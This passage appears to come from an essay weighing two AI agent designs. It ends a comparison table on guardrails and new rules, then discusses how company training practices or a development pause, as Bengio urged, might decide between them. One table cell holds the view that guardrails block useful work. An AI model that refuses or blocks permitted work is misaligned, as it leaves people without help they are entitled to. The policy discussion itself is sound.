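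| Cost of guardrails | They prevent harm with little loss of usefulness | They block so much useful work that agents lose their advantage |
| New rules | They require monitoring, audits and incident reports | They require proof of safety that only a different design can supply |

How companies train their models is the most direct evidence, because a company could replace a product's basic design without changing its name or appearance. It may also be the hardest evidence for outsiders to observe, since companies reveal little about their training. A third possibility is that governments or developers pause development of more capable systems, as Bengio has urged. Neither design would then win soon, much as US utilities bought neither the AP600 nor its rivals.
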